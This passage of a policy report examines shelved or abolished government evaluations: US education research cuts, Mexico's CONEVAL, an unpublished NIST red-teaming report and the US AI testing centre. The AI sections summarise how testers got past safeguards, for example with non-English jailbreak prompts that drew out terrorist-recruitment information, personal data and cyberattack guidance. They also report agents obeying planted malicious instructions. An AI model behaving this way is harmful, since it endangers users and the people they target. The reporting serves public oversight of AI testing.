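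The institute was particularly exposed to contract cancellations because it has always had a small staff and relied on private research firms and nonprofits, as FutureEd explains. GAO, Congress's auditor, later counted 108 cancelled contracts. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences* (December 2026) reports that department officials said they had ended the contracts without consulting the institute's acting director.

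The announced total exaggerates the savings because a contract's value includes money the government has already spent. GAO valued the 108 contracts at about $791 million, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*. The department took back about $136 million that it had committed to them but not spent, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff*. It also saved whatever it would have committed later. FutureEd reports that many of the projects were nearly finished and mostly paid for. By cancelling these, the department gave up their results and saved only the remaining cost.

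The projects that stopped included Charting My Path for Future Success, a trial of coaching for teenagers with disabilities who were preparing to leave school, and the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, which was meant to follow children who had started kindergarten in 2023 through primary school. Stopping either kind of study midway does more damage than delaying it. Researchers can't learn what the full coaching programme would have done if schools stop it halfway through the trial, and they can't go back to test children in first grade once that year has passed.

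The cost of each abandoned study is hard to establish. The department gave reporters neither a list of the cancelled contracts nor a reason for cancelling them, according to K-12 Dive. The institute's officials "generally would not answer questions" from GAO about the cancellations, according to Higher Ed Dive. The Education Department Office of Inspector General found that the largest cancelled contracts were for educational studies, some of which the law appears to require. An acting inspector general seems to have lost the post over the office's report, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*.

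The department then dismissed most of the people who managed the studies. The institute had 192 staff in January 2025 and 22 a year later, mainly because of layoffs in March 2025. Its statistics centre went from 104 staff to 12. The acting director had estimated in February that the institute needed 166 positions to do what the law required, according to IBTimes UK. In March the department decided that the institute needed 20, and GAO found that the department had no documents or analysis to support that number.

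Nobody has shown that officials cancelled these studies because of what they might find. The cuts were too broad for that to explain most of them, and in many cases there were no findings yet. In the formaldehyde case, by contrast, officials held back a particular draft. But cancelling studies that were close to completion fits the definition of shelving, whatever the motive. Cancelling a contract also lets an official avoid bad news without leaving much evidence, because nobody has to read a report or refuse to release it.

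### The administration's reasons

DOGE said it was cutting waste and gave the example of a contractor paid $1.5 million to "observe mailing and clerical operations" at a mail centre. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department also cited a $4.6 million contract to organise online and face-to-face meetings, and a $3 million report which found that schools had not used earlier reports.

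Some of this may well have been waste, though a finding that schools ignore the government's reports would probably be useful to the institute that writes them. But the three examples come to about $9 million, or 1 per cent of the announced total, and they don't explain why the department ended the other contracts. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, several of those contracts delivered research that Congress had mandated.

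There was a better case for reform. In May 2025 the department hired Amber Northern, of the right-leaning Thomas B. Fordham Institute, to review IES. She found that it had become slow and disconnected from classrooms, according to The EDU Ledger's *Institute of Education Sciences Has Lost Touch With Classrooms, Internal Report Finds*. Her report called for leaner, more relevant and timelier work, according to Sawchuk and Stone (2026). But she submitted it a year after the cancellations, so it cannot have guided them, and slowness is a poor reason to abandon studies that are about to finish.

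Department officials told GAO that ending the contracts had let the institute "assess and redesign contracts when necessary and avoid additional obligations". But by September 2026, neither the department nor the institute could produce any analysis of what to do about the cancelled contracts.

### In court

Researchers sued in Maryland and Washington, DC, and their cases have gone differently so far. The American Educational Research Association and the Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness filed the Maryland case in April 2025, asking Judge Stephanie Gallagher to restore the staff and contracts while the case proceeded. She refused that June because the groups had not shown standing or a clear right to such broad relief, and because she thought granting it would amount to micromanaging the agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Educational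 Research Association v. U.S. Department of Education*. She did accept that the institute "is not doing a number of tasks Congress requires of it", Inside Higher Ed reports.

Gallagher ruled against the groups again on 18 November 2026. The government's only document from the time that explained the layoffs was a one-page organisational chart with the dismissed staff highlighted in red. She called the record "quite literally a paper-thin one" but concluded that she lacked the authority to reverse the cuts (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows*). IBTimes UK reports that the groups lost on standing, because they had not shown that the relief they wanted would repair their injuries.

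In Washington, Judge Trevor McFadden let two similar suits go ahead in February 2026. He held that the research groups had adequately alleged that they lost information the law entitles them to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Fails to Escape Suit Over Research Cuts* (2026). The plaintiffs in the 2007 climate case had lost a similar argument about the National Climate Assessment, because Congress had ordered officials to send it only to the president and Congress. The education act requires the institute to make its data public, which gives researchers a stronger claim.

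According to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs, McFadden also rejected the government's argument that these were contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that mostly awards money. The group also reports that, after being sued, the department reinstated the 2024 edition of a national survey of how students pay for college and dropped a plan to end researchers' remote access to restricted data.

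*Judge Questions Why Vacatur Fails In Ed. Data Collection Suit* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 24 November 2026 the judge asked why setting aside the cancellations would not be enough to remedy the harm. A win for the plaintiffs could help a lot with regular surveys that the institute can restart, but it would help much less with a trial that stopped nearly two years earlier and whose participants have since left school.

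### The institute in 2026

By May 2026 the institute had hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off the year before, and it later advertised at least twelve more jobs. Lieberman reports that the rehired staff had together received about $300,000 in severance. GAO estimated that the departures cost $19 million in severance, paid leave and other expenses, and saved $33 million in salaries and benefits. It concluded that the department "did not understand IES's workforce needs" when it made the cuts. The department's press secretary replied that hiring for specialised skills was "disciplined, agile management" and that GAO had ignored the institute's successes.

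The department has put money back into 32 of the 108 cancelled contracts, although IBTimes UK notes that some of those payments may be settlements with contractors rather than funding for resumed work. The 2025 *Condition of Education* came out eleven months late and was shorter than usual, but the 2026 edition was on time. In September 2026, two people were doing five of the six leadership jobs, and the post of evaluation commissioner had been vacant since July 2025.

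Congress has kept funding the institute, but the White House budget office has been slow to release the money. The office normally releases, or "apportions", appropriated funds to agencies early in the year. It withheld much of the institute's 2025 money until mid-2026, a few months before the money expired, according to Education Week's *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (2026). Education groups sued in June, and in September a judge told the institute to speed up its spending. The institute spent close to $250 million in three months and had only $3.5 million of its 2025 budget left by 28 September.

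The budget office had also required the institute to follow President Trump's executive order against diversity programmes and a spending plan that the office approved. A federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the office had no power to impose these conditions in this way, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). But on 24 November the institute still could not use more than $450 million of its 2026 money, as Lieberman reports, and no judge had yet decided whether withholding it was legal.

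These delays matter for evaluations because a large study needs several years of steady funding. In August 2026, the institute announced its first research grant competitions in more than fifteen months, according to *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026). By late September it had not replaced the contractor that organised peer review, although the first applications were due on 1 October.

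The institute still exists in law, and its director still has the right to publish. Only Congress can abolish it, by repealing the 2002 act. Mexico's legislators, by contrast, had to amend the constitution to abolish CONEVAL, the country's evaluator of poverty and social policy.

### The Evidence Act

In January 2019, President Trump signed a broader law on evaluation, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act. It applies to the two dozen largest federal agencies. Each must appoint an evaluation officer based on expertise and without regard to political affiliation. Each must also prepare a list of the policy questions it wants to answer over four years, known as a learning agenda, and an annual plan of the significant evaluations it intends to carry out.

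The evaluation officer oversees the agency's evaluations and advises on their quality. But the act gives the officer no fixed term and no right to publish without clearance. It also has no general requirement that agencies release the results of the evaluations in their plans.

The White House budget office went further in March 2020, when it issued standards telling federal agencies to protect evaluators from political influence and to decide, before starting a study, how and when they would release its findings. Under the standards, agencies should publish the findings promptly once an evaluation is complete, in enough detail for others to check them.

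Neither the act nor the standards give the public a clear, enforceable right to the results. A court might order an agency to produce its annual plan, because the act specifically requires one, but someone seeking a particular unpublished evaluation would have a much weaker case. The standards are instructions from the budget office to other agencies, and courts generally don't let outsiders enforce such instructions. The budget office, which withheld the institute's money, is mainly responsible for enforcing them.

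The plans are still useful, much like Britain's evaluation register. If a study described in a plan never appears, outsiders at least know what to ask for. But the Evidence Act did little to protect evaluations at the Education Department in February 2025, when the department cancelled the contracts without consulting Matthew Soldner, who was both its evaluation officer and the acting director of IES.

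## Mexico's poverty and social policy evaluator, CONEVAL

On paper, Mexico gave its social policy evaluator a stronger legal position than the Institute of Education Sciences has ever had. In 2014 legislators wrote the National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL) into the constitution as an autonomous body. But they never passed the law needed to put that autonomy into effect, and in 2024 they amended the constitution again to abolish the council. The national statistics institute, INEGI, now measures poverty in its place, but it is much less clear how thoroughly anyone still checks whether Mexico's social programmes work.

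### A board the president did not choose

Congress created CONEVAL through a 2004 social development law to measure poverty and evaluate the programmes meant to reduce it. Under the official definition, people are poor if their income is too low to buy a basic basket of goods and services and they lack at least one of six social rights, such as schooling, health care or adequate housing.

The council began work in 2006 and published many findings that governments probably disliked. CONEVAL's *Autonomía de hecho y autonomía de derecho* (2014) lists some of them. Poverty rose by 3.8 million people between 2008 and 2012. The cash-transfer programme Oportunidades improved school attendance and nutrition among rural children but did not do as well in cities. Several farm programmes had given money to people who were already better off. By then the council had put more than 1,000 evaluation documents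 online. It also published the code behind its poverty figures, so anyone with INEGI's household survey could reproduce them.

CONEVAL sat inside the social development ministry (now the welfare ministry), and it credited its independence mainly to its unusual board. Six of the eight members were academics, and the other two came from the social development and finance ministries. A national commission with 44 votes elected the academics. State governments held most of those votes, and the federal executive held six. The academics kept their university jobs and worked for the council under contract, so the minister was not their boss.

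The president did, however, appoint the executive secretary, who ran the council from day to day.

### Autonomy without a law

The constitutional amendment of February 2014 would have closed that gap by making CONEVAL an autonomous body outside any ministry, with its own legal personality and assets. The Chamber of Deputies would choose its members, and its head would serve a five-year term that the president could not cut short.

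CONEVAL itself feared that parties in the Chamber would divide the seats among themselves, and that the best academics would not leave their universities if the posts became full-time. The council might then have lost its credibility even as it gained formal autonomy.

The constitutional autonomy never took effect, because the amendment needed a further law to set the rules for appointments and Congress did not pass one. The national commission extended the sitting academics' terms until the Chamber named successors. According to a statement by CONEVAL (2019), they were still serving under that extension five years later. When Congress closed CONEVAL in 2025, the decree still described it as a decentralised body under the welfare ministry.

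### The dismissal of 2019

On 22 July 2019 the government told Gonzalo Hernández Licona, CONEVAL's executive secretary since 2005, that President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had replaced him with José Nabor Cruz Marcelo, an economist at the National Autonomous University. Hernández Licona had published an article four days earlier warning against ignoring the different needs of federal institutions, according to González and González (2019) in *Economics*.

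In his farewell speech, *Despedida CONEVAL*, Hernández Licona (2019) accepted that the president had the power to replace him but objected to the budget. The government wanted to cut staffing costs by 20 per cent, abolish the deputy directors-general, who did most of the technical work, and reduce spending on research. He said the council was willing to save money and had offered another way to do it.

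The official notice from CONEVAL (2019) cited the president's power of appointment under the 2004 law, which still applied because the autonomy granted in 2014 was not in force. The case against the council's management was about money. On 26 July, CONEVAL replied to a report on its budget published that day. Judging from that reply, the report questioned Hernández Licona's long tenure, the growth in senior posts, the rent on a larger office and the spending on coffee.

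CONEVAL replied that it had started with 69 posts and that eight laws had since added to its duties. It pointed out that the finance ministry and the Chamber of Deputies had approved extra money for staff from 2017. The finance and welfare ministries had held back 48.7 million of the 98.9 million pesos (about $5 million) set aside for its research in 2019.

A new government may reasonably ask why an agency has grown, and the complaints about spending may have had some merit, but they don't explain why the research budget had to shrink by half. The timing of the dismissal suggests retaliation for the article but doesn't prove it, since the argument over cuts was already under way.

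In his speech, Hernández Licona said that the executive secretary could change a hundred times because the academics made the decisions. He seems to have been largely right about the poverty figures. In 2021, under his successor, the council reported that the number of poor people had risen from 51.9 million in 2018 to 55.7 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. When it later reported a fall, López Obrador said he was very happy and that nobody could take the achievement away, according to Vocero.

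### Seven bodies in one amendment

In February 2024 López Obrador proposed abolishing CONEVAL and six other bodies. Reforma's *Turnan a Ejecutivo extinción de órganos autónomos* (2024) lists the others, including the freedom-of-information institute, the competition and telecommunications regulators and the body that evaluated education. His party, Morena, kept the presidency that year under Claudia Sheinbaum. To change the constitution, it needed two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Morena and its allies won that many seats in the Chamber of Deputies but fell just short in the Senate, where they reached two-thirds with the help of a few senators elected for the opposition.

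The Chamber of Deputies approved the amendment in principle by 347 votes to 128, according to Emeequis (2024), and the final text by 332 to 119, according to Energía a Debate. On 26 November, Senate committee leaders called a meeting for the next day to issue a report on it, according to the Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales, y de Estudios Legislativos* (2024). The full Senate then passed it by 86 to 40, according to Puntualizando, two votes more than the required two-thirds. Twenty-one states and Mexico City ratified it, more than the seventeen required. It took effect in December, about a month after the first vote.

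Supporters argued that the amendment would save money and remove duplication. According to El Reportero de la Comunidad, the amendment required legislators to eliminate bodies whose functions overlapped with others. In the debates of the Cámara de Diputados, one deputy said abolishing CONEVAL would not affect poverty measurement because INEGI would take it over. Verónica Martínez, of the opposition PRI, replied that the savings from the whole reform would be insignificant compared with the damage to investment and trade relations.

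The argument about duplication is reasonable for poverty measurement. INEGI already ran the survey, and CONEVAL had published the code, so one institute could run the survey and measure poverty. The argument is much weaker for evaluation, which was not INEGI's job. Another PRI deputy, Lorena Piñón, made this point when the Chamber debated the implementing law, saying that INEGI produced data while CONEVAL evaluated policies (Rojas, 2025, *Diputados aprueban la extinción del Coneval*).

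The government closed CONEVAL as part of a much broader reform, as with the cancelled education contracts in the United States. Most of the other bodies in the amendment were regulators, and the council's latest poverty figures were good news for the president, so it would be hard to argue that the government closed it to bury a particular finding.

### Staff, money and archive

CONEVAL was still working in February 2025, when it publicly called on the state to continue both poverty measurement and evaluation (CONEVAL, 2025). The Chamber approved the implementing law that June by 353 votes to 126 (24 Horas, 2025). The official gazette published it on 16 July as the *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025), and CONEVAL ceased to exist the next day except to wind up its affairs.

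The decree ended the employment of everyone at CONEVAL. INEGI could hire the people it needed, within its own structure and budget, but didn't have to take any of CONEVAL's staff. It received the council's remaining money and property, and the decree ruled out permanent budget increases to pay for the change. A committee had twenty days to manage the handover.

CONEVAL also had to give INEGI all its databases, studies and reports, including unpublished ones. INEGI must put them on a public website "once reviewed". This is better than the treatment of the American climate reports, whose website went offline. But the decree sets no deadline for the review, so INEGI could legally leave an evaluation unpublished for a long time.

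### INEGI's first poverty figures

INEGI published its first poverty results in August 2025. Vocero reports that 8.3 million fewer people were poor in 2024 than in 2022, when CONEVAL had counted 46.8 million. That left 38.5 million people in poverty, compared with 51.9 million in 2018. The drop is large but consistent with the earlier series. CONEVAL's count had fallen by 8.9 million between 2020 and 2022, partly because people went back to work after the pandemic.

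Independent experts broadly accepted the result. In July the Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia (2025), a coalition of Mexican think tanks, universities and civil-society groups, had called the end of CONEVAL a significant loss for the country. A month later its statement *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI* (2025) praised INEGI's professionalism and its commitment to keeping CONEVAL's archive available. The coalition agreed that poverty had fallen since 2016 and highlighted the improvement in income from work.

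It also raised three questions about whether the new figures were comparable with the old ones. INEGI had changed the codes for household spending without providing a table to match them to the earlier ones. It had also altered the survey questions about health services and water supply, and had not explained why it dropped the previous criterion for water. Such changes can affect the official poverty figure. For example, a woman who has a low income and lacks only health care would no longer be officially poor if a reworded question recorded her as having it, even if her circumstances were the same.

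CONEVAL had also made its new figures incomparable with those from earlier years when it updated its indicators for 2018 to 2020, as Hernández Licona noted in Letras Libres (2022). The 2025 decree is meant to prevent this by requiring INEGI to ensure that earlier indicators can still be calculated after any update.

But Mexico has lost a check that worked in 2016. That July, INEGI released survey results in which the poorest households' real income had risen by 33.6 per cent in a year. CONEVAL publicly objected that the increase did not fit other data, and that INEGI had changed its methods without consulting it or publishing the technical details (El Universal, 2016). INEGI said it had improved the survey because people tend to understate their income, and its president told legislators there had been no fraud (El Universal, 2016). The new method may well have been better, but CONEVAL said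 it could not produce a comparable poverty series for 2015, so the public learned of the break in the data at once.

INEGI now runs the survey and calculates poverty from it, and no other official body has the job of objecting. Outside researchers can rerun the calculations, but if INEGI rewords a question, they can't know how people would have answered the old one.

In one respect the poverty figures are safer than before, because INEGI has real constitutional autonomy. The president needs the Senate's approval to appoint its five board members, who serve fixed terms. They can be removed only for serious cause, so no president could replace INEGI's head as López Obrador replaced Hernández Licona.

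### Who evaluates the programmes

A government can't learn from a poverty figure which of its policies worked. When poverty fell, López Obrador credited his strategy of putting the poor first, while the coalition of experts pointed to income from work. Both could be right, since a government can help the poor by raising the minimum wage as well as by handing out grants. Finding out what a particular grant achieved requires an evaluation with a comparison group.

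The 2025 decree split this work between INEGI and the finance ministry. INEGI is responsible for the "comprehensive evaluation" of social policy, a periodic review of whether programmes meet their social aims. It can do the review itself or have universities, research institutes or nonprofits do it. Government agencies must give INEGI the information it needs, and INEGI must publish the evaluation and report to Congress every year. The finance ministry took over CONEVAL's role in the system that tracks programmes' performance for the budget, and sets the yearly schedule of evaluations under the budget law.

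On paper, INEGI has a firmer duty to publish than the American education institute, whose director "may" release evaluations. The finance ministry is less able to judge programmes independently. It has good reason to look for waste, but it answers to the president, whose favourite programmes it pays for. CONEVAL's academics did not answer to the president, and the decree does not put outside academics in charge of evaluation at either institution.

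It is unclear how many evaluations INEGI and the finance ministry have commissioned or published in 2026. The law still requires public bodies to post their evaluation plans online by the end of each April, so a missing plan should be easy to notice. A plan for few or superficial evaluations is harder to challenge, because the decree does not specify how many programmes INEGI must examine or how closely. Its rules on poverty figures are much more exact, requiring INEGI to produce them for every state at least every two years and for every municipality every five.

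## The unpublished US government report on testing AI systems, 2024

The first known case of a government shelving an evaluation of AI systems left very little on the record, unlike the abolition of CONEVAL, which Mexico's legislators approved in public votes. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, helped to run an exercise in which volunteers attacked four companies' AI products. The participants wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it. Unnamed people told the magazine Wired that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials serving under President Biden shelved the report without needing a request from the new government.

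### From an online contest to Arlington

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. NIST's partner was Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reports that anyone in the United States could enter the online first round, and that companies could volunteer their AI office tools to be tested in the second.

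The first round attracted 457 people, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organisers' account (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Contestants tried to make chatbots give harmful food advice, invent travel routes or reveal the endings of television series. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. In its instructions to testers, NIST (2025) explains that a spoiler represented anything a system ought to withhold, such as private or dangerous information.

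The organisers invited the thirty top scorers to the second round, held over two days at a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. One of the thirty, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that plain language was often enough to get round a product's safeguards.

Four companies had volunteered products. Meta offered Llama, an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and run). Synthesia offered software for making videos with lifelike talking avatars, and Anote offered a platform for building AI models. Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, offered a security system.

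The testers worked in two teams. They first tried to make each product misbehave in ways that matched six categories of risk, then judged whether those categories were useful for testing a product.

The categories came from NIST AI 600-1, the volume on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues. President Biden had ordered NIST to write it, and the agency released the final version on 26 July 2024 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, 2024). It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, beginning with help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (DLA Piper, 2024). Companies follow the framework voluntarily. The Arlington exercise took place three months after the document's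 release, so it was an early check on whether the framework worked in practice.

### 139 ways past the safeguards

The testers found 139 new ways to get round the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises Wired's reporting. When they wrote to Llama in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, they could get information about joining terrorist groups. They also got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. Llama's weakness is a familiar one, because developers have done much of their safety training in English, and a model that has learned to refuse a request in English may still answer it in Gujarati.

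The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report. It is a count of successes, so a reader would also need to know how many attempts failed before calling any of the products unsafe. It also depends on how the testers counted, since the same trick used in four languages could be recorded as one discovery or four.

Synthesia published its own share of the results. It says testers made more than 40 attempts to create avatars, some using the faces of celebrities or politicians, and that its systems blocked every attempt to copy a person without consent. It says testers also made more than 75 attempts to produce videos that broke its content rules, and that one succeeded, producing a misleading clip about sunlight and cancer. If these figures are right and the report counted successes similarly, nearly all of the 139 must have been against the other three companies' products.

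Companies had an obvious reason to publish good results, as Synthesia did, and to keep quiet about bad ones. Because officials held back the joint report, the public had only Synthesia's flattering account of its own product and second-hand summaries of the rest.

The companies themselves lost less, because their representatives were in the room and could start fixing what they saw. Developers building products on Llama probably lost the most. Kennedy and colleagues point out that such developers may do little testing of their own because they trust that the underlying model is safe. A developer with customers in Gujarat, for example, would have wanted to know that the model wasn't safe.

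### Risk categories too vague to use

The testers' assessment of the framework was likely to stay useful longer than the 139 attacks, because companies replace their models often and guidance tends to last for years. The Decoder reports that some of the framework's categories proved too vaguely defined to be useful in practice.

Synthesia's account suggests how this can happen. According to Synthesia, the attempts to make avatars without consent came under a category called "Human-AI Configuration". NIST wrote that category mainly about people who use AI and come to rely on it too much, mistake it for a person or grow attached to it. Someone whose face a stranger has copied from YouTube may never have used the system. If one category can cover both users' attachment to AI and the copying of someone's face, a company that reports testing for "Human-AI Configuration" has told its customers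 very little about what it tested.

Vague categories also make results hard to compare. Two testers can disagree about whether the same chatbot answer is a failure, so a product may score better in one exercise than in another only because different people did the marking. Even precise rules leave some doubt. In the pilot study that included the online round, annotators read conversations to judge whether a chatbot had broken a rule such as the ban on spoilers. NIST reports that the annotator could not tell in 111 of the 741 initial judgements.

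The organisers were not neutral on this question. Kennedy and colleagues write that they designed the exercise partly in response to an existing complaint that common lists of AI risks are too general to apply to a particular product and its users. But the organisers were hardly hostile to NIST, since Reva Schwartz, who helped write AI 600-1, also co-wrote their paper. Their criticism was the sort an agency needs when it revises a document, and companies already using the framework could have learned from it which categories they had to define for themselves.

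### Who held the report back

There is good evidence that NIST did not release the report when it was due. In September 2025, a participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report "was never published". The participant adds that "it was January 2025" and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

Why the report was not published is much less certain. According to The Decoder, several anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Neither The Decoder nor the participant names the official who made the decision or mentions a written order.

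The dates fit the sources' explanation. The conference ended ten days before Donald Trump won the election, and his party's platform had promised to repeal the Biden order under which NIST wrote AI 600-1. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Officials at NIST could easily have guessed that a report built around that framework would be unwelcome.

But a former NIST staff member told Wired that it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under Biden, and compared the situation to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. This is one person's recollection. If it is accurate, the report already faced a slow and reluctant clearance process, and the election may only have settled whether it would be published.

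Participants had other theories. One suspected that officials suppressed the report out of political hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another possibility was that the government had lost interest in everyday harms and cared mainly about AI that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Both theories concern the new administration's priorities, so they would better explain why it left the report unpublished than why the report was withheld in the first place. NIST's later publications also count slightly against the DEI theory. In November 2025, under Trump, the agency published its report on the pilot study. That report describes the meal-planning task as a stand-in for risks "such as harmful bias".

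The government may also have had an innocent reason for not publishing the report, which documented working attacks. Security researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. This would have justified a delay of some months or a version without the exact prompts, but not withholding the criticism of the framework, which was of no use to attackers. Singapore's government, which ran a similar exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024, published a report on it in February 2025.

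Whoever decided not to publish the report, the decision did not bind the next administration. Trump's appointees inherited the report and could have released it at any time after 20 January 2025, but they may never have heard of it. Incoming officials have to know about a study to suppress it themselves, but if their predecessors shelved it in anticipation of their objections, it can stay unpublished without their ever learning that it exists.

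### Was the caution reasonable?

Outgoing officials often avoid decisions that would bind their successors, usually rightly. That is a weak reason not to publish this report, because a finding that a chatbot answers certain questions in Marathi doesn't commit any government to a policy.

A stronger defence is that the staff may have been protecting the rest of their work. NIST's AI testing depended heavily on the goodwill of whoever ran the Commerce Department, and a report that dealt with disinformation, published days before the inauguration, could have made the whole programme a target. The programme survived. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot study, which covered seven applications from five organisations, and NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations in September 2026. Nobody can say whether publishing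 the Arlington report would have ended the programme.

The outgoing administration's health department released its draft alcohol study days before Trump took office, so the public still had the draft when the new administration withheld the final version. NIST could have done the same with a draft of the Arlington report.

Congress had not ordered the exercise, so no statute required a report or set a deadline for one. NIST did say on its web page *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* that it would post reports related to the pilot study. That promise may not have covered the Arlington event, and it would probably have been as hard to enforce as the climate programme's promise to publish drafts.

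The organisers could speak more freely than NIST's staff, and in October 2025 they presented the exercise at a workshop of the same conference. Their short paper describes the exercise's design but not its results, which were left for the talk. It attributes the event to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Axios and Synthesia had both named NIST a year earlier and the paper's acknowledgements thank "our colleagues at NIST". The paper doesn't explain why it describes the partner as undisclosed.

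### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Six months after taking office, the Trump administration published its plan for AI policy. The Decoder notes that the plan calls for the kind of red-teaming that the volunteers had done in Arlington. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, later ran a large red-teaming contest with the security company Gray Swan and other partners, and published what it learned in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. So the new administration had no general objection to publishing red-teaming results in its first year or so, though it later told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of frontier models.

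If officials withheld the report because they expected the new government to dislike red-teaming, they were mistaken. They would have had more reason to worry about the subject matter. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST revise its risk management framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". AI 600-1 is a companion to that framework, and one of the two categories that testers used on Synthesia's product, "Information Integrity", covers false and misleading content.

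An administration is entitled to change its predecessor's voluntary guidance. But the testers had complained that some categories were too vague, and deleting a word such as "misinformation" doesn't make the remaining ones clearer. NIST staff with access to the agency's files could look up which definitions had failed in Arlington and why, but a company or researcher who wanted to argue for a better definition had no official report to cite.

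## The US centre for testing frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

The Arlington exercise was a single event, but NIST also houses the US government's permanent centre for testing frontier AI models. The centre has had three names since 2023, and in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. Members of Congress have introduced bills to establish the centre in law, but none has passed, so each administration has been free to decide what the centre tests and what it may publish.

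### A safety institute inside NIST

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, as governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department many tasks on AI, including guidance on how to test it. The order did not create the institute, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, set it up within NIST to do much of the work the order assigned.

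The institute could test unreleased models only if their developers agreed. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI promised it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, so the institute could decide from the start whether to publish.

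The institute published two model reports that year, both with its British counterpart. The November report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December report covered OpenAI's o1. The testers mainly examined how much the models could help with biology, hacking and software development. The American team gave o1 forty public hacking challenges, and it solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model. The team also found that publicly known tricks usually defeated Claude's built-in safeguards. Both companies had released their models before the reports came out, so nobody could use the findings to argue against a release. But the institute had published the unflattering result about Claude's safeguards, an American company's product, within weeks of the model's launch.

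President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This removed much of the institute's assignment but did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that officials had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI the industry's main contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

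### The reports on Chinese models

The centre's best-known reports under its new name compared Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, so one that obeys such an instruction might send a user's passwords to a stranger.

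In its AI Action Plan, the administration had asked the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The centre did this in December 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. In May 2026 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

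These reports suited an administration that wanted to show America was ahead, but the centre also had a practical reason to publish more about Chinese models. DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, so the centre could download and run them on its own servers. It needed no agreement with the developers and had no confidential access to protect.

### Two directors and a deleted announcement

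In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House asked him to resign after four days. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

In May the centre announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A press-release service still has a copy of the announcement. The centre said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Companies often supplied versions with reduced or missing safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what a model could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

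White House officials then told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times. The announcement contained no test results, but it gave the public a rough measure of how much testing had never led to a report, since the centre had published assessments of only a handful of models.

### Executive Order 14409

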